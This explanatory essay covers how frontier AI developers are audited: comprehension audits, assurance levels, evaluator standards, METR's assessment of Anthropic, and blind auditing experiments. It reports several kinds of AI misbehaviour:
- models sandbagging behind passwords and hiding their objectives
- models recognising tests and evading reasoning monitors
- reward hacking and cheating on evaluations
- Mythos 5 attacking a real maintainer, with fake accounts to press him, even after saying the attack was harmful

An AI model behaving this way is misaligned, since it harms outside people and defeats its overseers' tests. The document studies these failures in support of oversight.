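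Chan and colleagues would also sort defects by the kind of review each piece of work received. That comparison could mislead a developer if engineers read the riskiest changes most closely, because closely read code may then have more defects than code nobody read. Assigning some changes to full review at random would avoid the problem.

Developers have begun to publish their own measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also promises in it that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. It is uncertain how much of this the public will see. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence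 they found most informative.

Bodkin and colleagues also object that, for all these measures, nobody has said what value should make a developer stop. If review time falls by 30%, a manager can always answer that the tools have improved. They propose an examination with a pass mark instead.

### The comprehension audit

The audit examines a contribution, which is a piece of research or engineering with a single purpose, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

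Suppose a team of four has used agents to rebuild the grader for the code-writing model. The auditors already work inside the company, have spent weeks learning its systems and have technical skills comparable to the team's. They choose the new grader at random, or because the team's output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. Then they study the code, the experiments and the record of decisions without telling the team. If they chose the grader at random, the examination has to go ahead. Otherwise, if they find good evidence that the team understands the grader, or find little risk, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why.

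The team gets little notice of the examination, so that nobody has time to learn the system from scratch. The meeting is like a thesis defence and lasts about ninety minutes. The engineers may use AI to find and display a file but not to analyse it or compose an answer. Auditors ask what the grader does, why the team built it that way and how it fails, and follow up on the answers. The engineers must say when an answer rests on something they learned after approving the work.

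No single engineer has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one person must meet the required standard:

| Required understanding | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

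The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by a colleague's departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. In a fictional case from the proposal, a team describes very well how its software ranks training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. When the auditors ask about experiments that stop early, the team leader says the software excludes them. The code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished experiment could rank first, and nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every change to the code.

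After a failure, the developer must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. Individuals face no discipline, since fear would encourage them to hide gaps in their understanding. The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team can't use the appeal as extra time to study. The pause continues during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. If failures occur across the company, it must change its safety framework.

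### How many audits are enough

Suppose nobody properly understands 5% of a developer's contributions. By the formula used for planted faults, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.952

Auditors can also miss a gap in someone's understanding. If they notice four out of five gaps, each audit's chance of exposing one falls from 5% to 4%, and the developer needs 74 audits instead of 59. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two audits a week for a pilot. At that pace, even 59 would take about seven months, during which the staff and the code would change.

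If a quarter of contributions are not understood, 11 audits are enough for the same 95% chance. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but can easily miss one neglected system. Auditors can look for neglected systems by following warning signs, such as vague instructions to agents, little inspection of their output or documentation that no longer matches the code. They should report those audits separately, because a sample chosen for its warning signs will exaggerate the overall failure rate.

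### Objections

The audits could slow research down, a worry that Bodkin and colleagues partly address by limiting the number of audits and the time any unit must give to them. They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the developer's. At the same rate, 59 audits would take auditors about 2,700 hours and the developer about 400, which a frontier developer could easily spare. The larger burden is the reading engineers would have to do to pass, and the delay to a release when they fail. This slowdown is deliberate, but it gives a developer in a race good reason to weaken the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the strongest remedy would be a legal requirement on all competitors.

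An engineer can also understand a design thoroughly and still miss a flaw in it, and the proposal allows for this. In its second fictional case, an engineer sees a benchmark score swing by six points, runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports only the second run. Under questioning, the engineer can list the possible causes but can't justify discarding the first run. The team still passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues want a failure to mean only that people have lost track of their work, and think teams will be more honest if admitting a scientific mistake doesn't stop a release. This is reasonable, but it makes a pass weak evidence that the reported results are right. A regulator would still need planted faults to find out whether reviewers catch errors.

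The hardest objection is that human comprehension may become impossible. The limited tier partly addresses this because it doesn't require anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before its difficulty does, and a developer can deal with volume by slowing down. If models start to produce designs that no expert can follow, teams would fail the audit and the work would stop, which Bodkin and colleagues accept. They would require human oversight until a developer has a strong safety case for doing without it, and no developer has one. Whether someone sees this as a harmful delay or as the audit working as intended will depend on whether they think AI reviewers will soon be more reliable than people.

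No developer has tried the audit yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade separately, and the organisers would look for at least 90% agreement. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy. To reduce that doubt, the organisers could give the same examination to a few volunteers who had read only an AI-written summary, and hide the authorship records from the auditors. If the volunteers passed too, the examination would be too easy.

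## How an independent audit is carried out

The comprehension audit examines how well one team understands one piece of work. An auditor judging a claim about the whole company also needs records, tests and the developer's written arguments. Suppose the developer of the code-writing model tells customers that "every release is checked by a supervisor that catches serious faults". Before each release, the grader and a few engineers review a large batch of the code the new version writes, and a serious fault should stop the release. The developer hires an outside auditor to check whether the claim is true.

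### Agreeing on scope and access

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, recommends the structure of ISAE 3000, a standard that accountants use for examining things other than accounts. The standard separates the party responsible for the thing being examined, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work, the practitioner who gives a conclusion and the people who will use that conclusion. In the example, the developer holds the first three roles. The standard allows this, but the customers who will rely on the report then have no say in its scope, and the developer could leave out whatever it expects to fail. A regulator that commissioned the same audit might choose a different scope.

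The auditor and the developer next have to turn the claim into criteria:

| Part of the claim | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| "Every release" | Every version that customers or the developer's own staff could use between January and June, including small updates |
| "Is checked" | The supervisor recorded a verdict before the release, and nobody released a version it had rejected |
| "A supervisor" | The grader and the engineers who review its ratings |
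| "Catches" | Misses fewer than 1% of planted faults, with 95% confidence |
| "Serious faults" | Faults on an agreed list, such as code that lets an outsider log in, or a repair that only hides the error |

The contract also settles what the auditor may see and for how long, and who controls the report. Brundage and colleagues list several kinds of access, including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Access should be in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. Developers reasonably worry that each extra kind of access creates another opportunity to steal the model or tamper with it.

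The terms of a review can differ a good deal even between the same two organisations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto its publication or redact any part of it. The review, written for METR from one internal document, describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the conclusions did not change. Sixteen days later, METR published a much larger assessment. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The second arrangement is safer for the public because METR can disclose redactions, whereas the public may never learn of a vetoed review.

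### From documents to an opinion

The auditor reads documents first, because they show whom to interview and what to test. In the example, the release policy and the minutes of release meetings list twelve versions, but the log of the servers that deliver the model shows thirteen. In separate interviews, two engineers explain that the thirteenth was an urgent fix, which a manager considered too small to need review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues like this emerge. A contract that limited the audit to "the twelve releases listed" would have kept the thirteenth out of the report.

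The auditor then tests the supervisor by planting 299 new faults from the agreed list. The supervisor misses four, or 1.3%, but with a sample of this size the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, so the supervisor fails the agreed criterion.

The developer now sees a draft. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. If the developer can show that the thirteenth version was never available to anyone, the auditor should check this and change the report. If it asks the auditor to replace "missed four faults" with "caught nearly 99% of faults", it is disputing the emphasis, and the auditor can refuse.

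An auditor can help keep this exchange honest by publishing both versions of its review. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR released both its original review and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the changes Anthropic planned to make. An appendix sets out the differences, and METR advised readers to use the original.

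The same review shows why auditors should give separate opinions on a conclusion and the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up AI research considerably before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had only said that it agreed, readers would not have known this, and Anthropic could have used the same weak method for its next model.

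In the example, the auditor's opinion is that the claim is false as worded, because the supervisor checked only twelve of thirteen releases and did not meet the limit on missed faults. The full report goes to the board and senior managers, and perhaps to a regulator. The public may get a redacted version. A law that requires the audit may also specify what the report must contain.

The report should also state when its conclusion stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. METR's opinion on the February report was limited in a similar way, covering only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. For the supervision claim, the auditor might withdraw the opinion if the developer replaced the grader or let another team release models without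 the release meeting's approval.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors could publish the same conclusion about the supervisor after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show the difference. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor uses more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, the auditor can also rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

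The following table applies the levels to the supervision claim. The details of access and time are estimates for this example.

| Level | Access and time | What the auditor still assumes | What the auditor could report | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The current model and grader, and documents the developer selects; a few weeks | The documents are honest and complete, and the version under test is the one in use | "The supervisor missed 4 of 299 planted faults. The developer told us that it checks every release." | Yes; the best practice as of January 2026 |
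| AAL-2 | Also release records, server logs, internal models and interviews; several months | The developer has not forged its own logs | "The supervisor checked twelve of the thirteen releases we found, and missed more faults than the limit allows." | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Every system and team that could release a model, with logs from outside the company; a year or more | The developer has not organised a deception that defeats the outside logs too | "We found no other unchecked release anywhere in the company, and its controls make another unlikely." | No |
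| AAL-4 | Permanent access, and evidence that the developer cannot forge | The agreed list includes the faults that matter | "There was no other unchecked release, and the developer did not hide anything that would change our findings." | No |

The audit described above would be roughly AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor with the developer's list of twelve releases would not have found the thirteenth.

An audit's level grades the audit, not the supervisor. An AAL-4 audit could find with great confidence that a supervisor is useless, so a customer would be badly wrong to take "audited at AAL-4" as a mark of safety. Even an audit at the highest level does not show how the supervisor handles faults that nobody thought to plant.

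A wider scope can also make some results less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. An AAL-3 auditor would know more about the company as a whole, but might have less precise numbers for its systems than an AAL-1 auditor has for one grader.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI, and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced developers. The top two levels need further research, likely in part because the schemes for proving how a developer trained a model are unfinished.

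### AEF-1, condition by condition

The levels describe how far a finished audit can be trusted. AEF-1 deals with the circumstances in which evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, wrote these minimum conditions, which run to about 19 pages with a checklist at the end. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, describes five areas and how it meets each:

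1. Access and resources. The evaluator needs a model as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools and settings. SecureBio also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what a person could do after getting around them. If its access was insufficient, its public report has to admit this.
2. Conflicts of interest. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator discloses its funding and other ties. SecureBio accepts money for its costs on some projects, but never on condition of a particular result.
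3. Control of the analysis. The evaluator chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the report. The developer may read a draft in order to point out confidential business information.
4. Transparent methods and results. The report names the tests, tools, settings and model versions, and the period of access, so that readers can interpret the scores.
5. Sensitive information. The evaluator may withhold trade secrets and material that could help someone do harm. The developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable, and the evaluator states whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

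Much of AEF-1 relies on disclosure. An evaluator that had too little time can still publish if it says so. Readers who know the subject can allow for this, but customers won't know to if they see only that the work followed AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, also finds gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules, such as a question that covers current employment but not pending job offers.

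### Six working days with GPT-5.5

According to its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, a span of six weekdays. Other outside reviewers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

Six days were enough for automated tests, including one of 322 questions about practical virology. The later version scored 52% on it, more than any of the human experts who had taken it. Three biologists also questioned the models for about 22 hours in total. They found that the models usually steered risky requests towards safer answers, but that harmless-sounding framing could sometimes weaken a refusal. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could break the safeguards, and reported that it was uncertain about this. This is a serious gap in judging whether the model is safe to release,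 but SecureBio disclosed it, in line with the standard.

The type of access mattered as well as the time. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, but the model had still learned to refuse them. In a protein design test, it refused most tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. For the next model, OpenAI also provided a variant without learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the two versions on a test of whether a model could get around the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. The customer version refused outright, while the unrestricted variant achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, although its method would be inconvenient in practice. With only the customer version, SecureBio would have learned nothing about what a person could do with the model after getting past its refusals.

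SecureBio tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had released it to a limited set of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. This result came too late to inform the limited release, but OpenAI could use it to decide on a wider one.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, had far more time and access. It measured the pace of research rather than whether supervision works, but it followed the same steps as the audit in the example. The assessment concerned a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. In the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic denied in its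 August risk report that its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to investigate.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen staff, and used internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

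The main measurement used Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmark scores. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

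Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because METR had access to models that the company had not released and included them.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration, partly by elimination. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. According to Rodriguez, it concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR gave little weight to the staff's estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain, because the estimate came from informal polls that people had answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

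Whether Anthropic had crossed its line is unclear from these numbers, because two lies well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then on a simple additive split AI alone brings the pace to about 1.7. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

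METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, that it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, and it had no confidence in that conclusion.

The main limit for readers is that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, though METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a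 respectable reason, and Anthropic did let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for the company. But the public has to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. A second team with the same access could check it without publishing anything more. More than a hundred signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask developers to admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

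METR's work probably went beyond AAL-1 in its access to non-public data. But it examined only one question and used figures that Anthropic supplied, so it fell short of the company-wide view that AAL-2 calls for.

### Yearly reports or continuous monitoring

Anthropic kept training models while METR was there. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At that pace, about nine models would finish training between yearly reports.

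Suppose the developer of the code-writing model changes something in its supervision every week, and each change has a 2% chance of making the auditor's main finding false. The finding then has a 77% chance of still holding after three months and a 35% chance (0.98⁵²) after a year. More frequent audits would help, but a full audit that takes several months cannot be repeated every quarter. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that a model can respond differently to the same input by chance, so a single test would not verify the model even if the developer changed nothing.

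Brundage and colleagues therefore propose checking different things at different intervals. In the example, a yearly audit could examine what changes slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release and whether engineers feel able to object. A new version or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review. Software would monitor what changes daily. It could plant a few faults in the supervisor's work each day, and alert the auditor whenever someone edited the grader's instructions or a version reached the servers without a verdict. With that last alert, the auditor would have learned of the thirteenth release within minutes instead of months.

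The objection to continuous monitoring is that a permanent auditor may lose its independence. Auditors who work beside the same engineers every day come to like them and share their assumptions. They also give advice, and an auditor that suggests a better alarm in March and judges the alarms in September is partly judging its own work. Bak-Coleman adds that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, and AEF-1 does not remove this pressure. Continuous monitoring increases it by making the relationship more valuable to the auditor.

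Automated monitoring is less exposed to this than people are, because a program that sends counts of missed faults to the auditor's own computers forms no personal ties, and the auditor needs few meetings to keep it running. The risk is greater when people decide what the counts mean, so a separate team that changes every year or two could write the opinion. New people would need weeks to learn the developer's systems, and would miss things that an experienced team would notice. A developer could also respond to bad figures by cutting off the data. The contract should let the auditor disclose this publicly, just as METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted its evidence.

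## What auditors can find, and what tests miss

An auditor can follow every step of a good audit and still miss a serious fault. Ordinary audits cannot show how often this happens, because a clean report looks the same whether the model is sound or the auditor overlooked something. Researchers therefore have one team train a model with a hidden flaw, and others who don't know what the flaw is try to find it.

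### Blind auditing experiments

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward model and conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but the experiment included no harmless models that the teams could wrongly accuse, so an auditor who suspected every model would have had an advantage.

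*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell harmless models from models that were sandbagging, or hiding what they can do. Sandbagging could let a model pass a test for dangerous abilities. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three did their best. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A "blue team" of the same size then had 160 working hours to find the sandbagging models.

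The blue team judged one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the one it had missed, but its final score of two out of five was below the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

One blue team and a handful of models cannot give a reliable detection rate, and the red team had designed these models so that their flaws would be hard to find. In a practice round with simpler models, the same kinds of questioning mostly worked. Flaws that arise by accident may also be easier to find, but a developer that wanted to mislead its auditors could hide flaws deliberately, as the red team did.

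The false alarms matter as much as the miss. Suppose 5% of new models have a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor flags all of them but also flags 20% of the sound models. Out of 100 models, the auditor would flag 5 correctly and 19 wrongly, and developers would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

### Automated auditors

A human team can investigate a model blind only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the people with AI agents, which can start afresh each time, and had them investigate the model from the Marks experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned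 each version and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and summaries of conversations from another automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the technique |

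Two of the tools made the agents perform worse. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false admissions.

Success also varied with the fault. Using chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. Success varied with how the model had learned the behaviour as well. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest.

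One of the behaviours closely resembles the reward hacking that the developer of the code-writing model has to worry about. When given an impossible programming problem, the model wrote answers that fitted only the tests and presented them as a complete solution. A tool that reads internal activity pointed the agents towards competitive programming, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for faked solutions.

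These rates give a rough idea of what a clean audit is worth. Suppose again that 5% of models have a hidden flaw, and that the auditor finds 58% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a flaw is:

(0.05 × 0.42) / (0.05 × 0.42 + 0.95) = 2.2%

If the auditor finds only 22% of flaws, a clean audit lowers the probability from 5% to 3.9%, which is hardly worth paying for. The true detection rates for a frontier model could be higher or lower. A more capable agent would probably use its tools better than Haiku 4.5 did, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws trained in on purpose may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

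### What each kind of access reveals

The two later experiments also show what auditors gain from different kinds of access:

| Access | What it revealed | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | More than half of the hidden behaviours, with enough variety in the prompts | Could not reliably separate sandbagging models from harmless ones |
| Internal activity | Signs of deception in a sandbagging model across many tests | Harmless odd habits set off false alarms |
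| Permission to train the model | The full ability of every sandbagging model, after a single correct example of the test task | Harmless models sometimes improved as well |

Access to a model's internal workings is of limited use to auditors who cannot interpret them. In the automated audits, tools for examining those workings raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. They never did as well as the best tools that used outputs alone. A standard that entitles auditors to a model's weights should therefore also give them time to develop and test their tools.

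The auditors could not see the training data in either experiment, but one result suggests that access could help a lot. One tool made a model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. An auditor with access to the training conversations could have seen this behavior in them directly.

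Company records can reveal faults that no test was looking for. Anthropic's first search for incidents in its cybersecurity tests covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a fourth surfaced in August during the preparation of material for METR, so METR's request for records helped before METR had read any of them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It reports that Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged and found no other cases as severe. Staff interviews can reveal gaps in such searches. The engineers who ran the first one could have told an auditor that it had left out some transcripts.

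### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

All of these methods become less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Evaluators usually measure this evaluation awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that the task may be a test, or by asking the model afterwards what the task was for.

Estimates of how often a model recognises that it is being tested can differ widely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only to selected organisations, for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend. The model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards, it identified the task as one 45% of the time. The 45% figure could be too high, since the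 question may itself prompt the suspicion, and 2% could be too low because a model need not write down everything it notices. Failure First's summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists unspoken awareness at about 29%.

A model's suspicions about its situation can also distort test results. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may behave worse because it believes nobody can get hurt, and the test will overestimate the danger. The test will underestimate the danger if the model behaves better because it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

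In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the same model's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledged that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. According to the extracts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Each finding makes the other more concerning, because evaluators rely on the same written reasoning to detect evaluation awareness.

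### The replay of the July incident

The study by Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began with an accident there. In July 2026, the institute was testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, while describing the maintainer as part of the simulation.

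The researchers tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that it could do no harm. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

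After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. An auditor who had only interviewed these models would have wrongly concluded that they would not attack.

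In Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than to stop once it had begun. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning beforehand cut the share of runs in which the model started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of runs, and clear evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. An evaluator who tested warnings only before the attack would have concluded that they mostly work.

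Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 other simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and looked in its reasoning for why it held back in the other runs:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
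| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They could not confirm this without detailed information about the training, which is another reason to give auditors access to that information. An auditor who doesn't know what caused a fault will struggle to tell whether the developer has fixed the fault or only removed its visible signs.

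### When a test measures something else

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked impractical, so its score partly reflects ability. A more capable model with the same disposition might attack. Tests of ability can mislead too. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may not reflect hacking skill. It also found that measured capability changes when agents are allowed to use more computing power.

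An evaluation standard could require evaluators to examine how the model reached a sample of its results, and to repeat important tests with a higher computing limit. It could also require them to try each test on one model known to have the fault being tested for and one known not to have it. If the test cannot distinguish between them, its result for another model is weak evidence.

The most successful remedy for hidden ability so far is to train the model briefly on the test task. One correct example restored full performance in every sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues tried. They recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging, although it is unreliable for detecting it. They caution that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. Examining transcripts also helps, and it revealed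 why GPT-5.5 held back, but it relies on the model's reasoning being honest.

### When a result does not carry over to real use

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's scenarios the order was reversed, with 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. The tests differ in what they count, and Astra's belief that its tools were fake may have raised its rate in AISI's scenarios. Still, if a result does not carry over to a similar test, customers have little reason to assume it will carry over to their own work.

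Some behaviour takes longer to appear than evaluators have to test a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic reviewed that model for 24 hours before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, under monitoring. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, although AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

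Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but by the usual sample-size rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million similar tasks could produce 10,000 attempts.

A standard could require evaluators to draw test tasks from real use and to state which tasks and tools a result covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test based on real use, which simulates deployment using internal traffic from the company's coding agent, Codex. The standard could also require developers to release a model in stages and compare its behaviour at each stage with predictions based on the tests.

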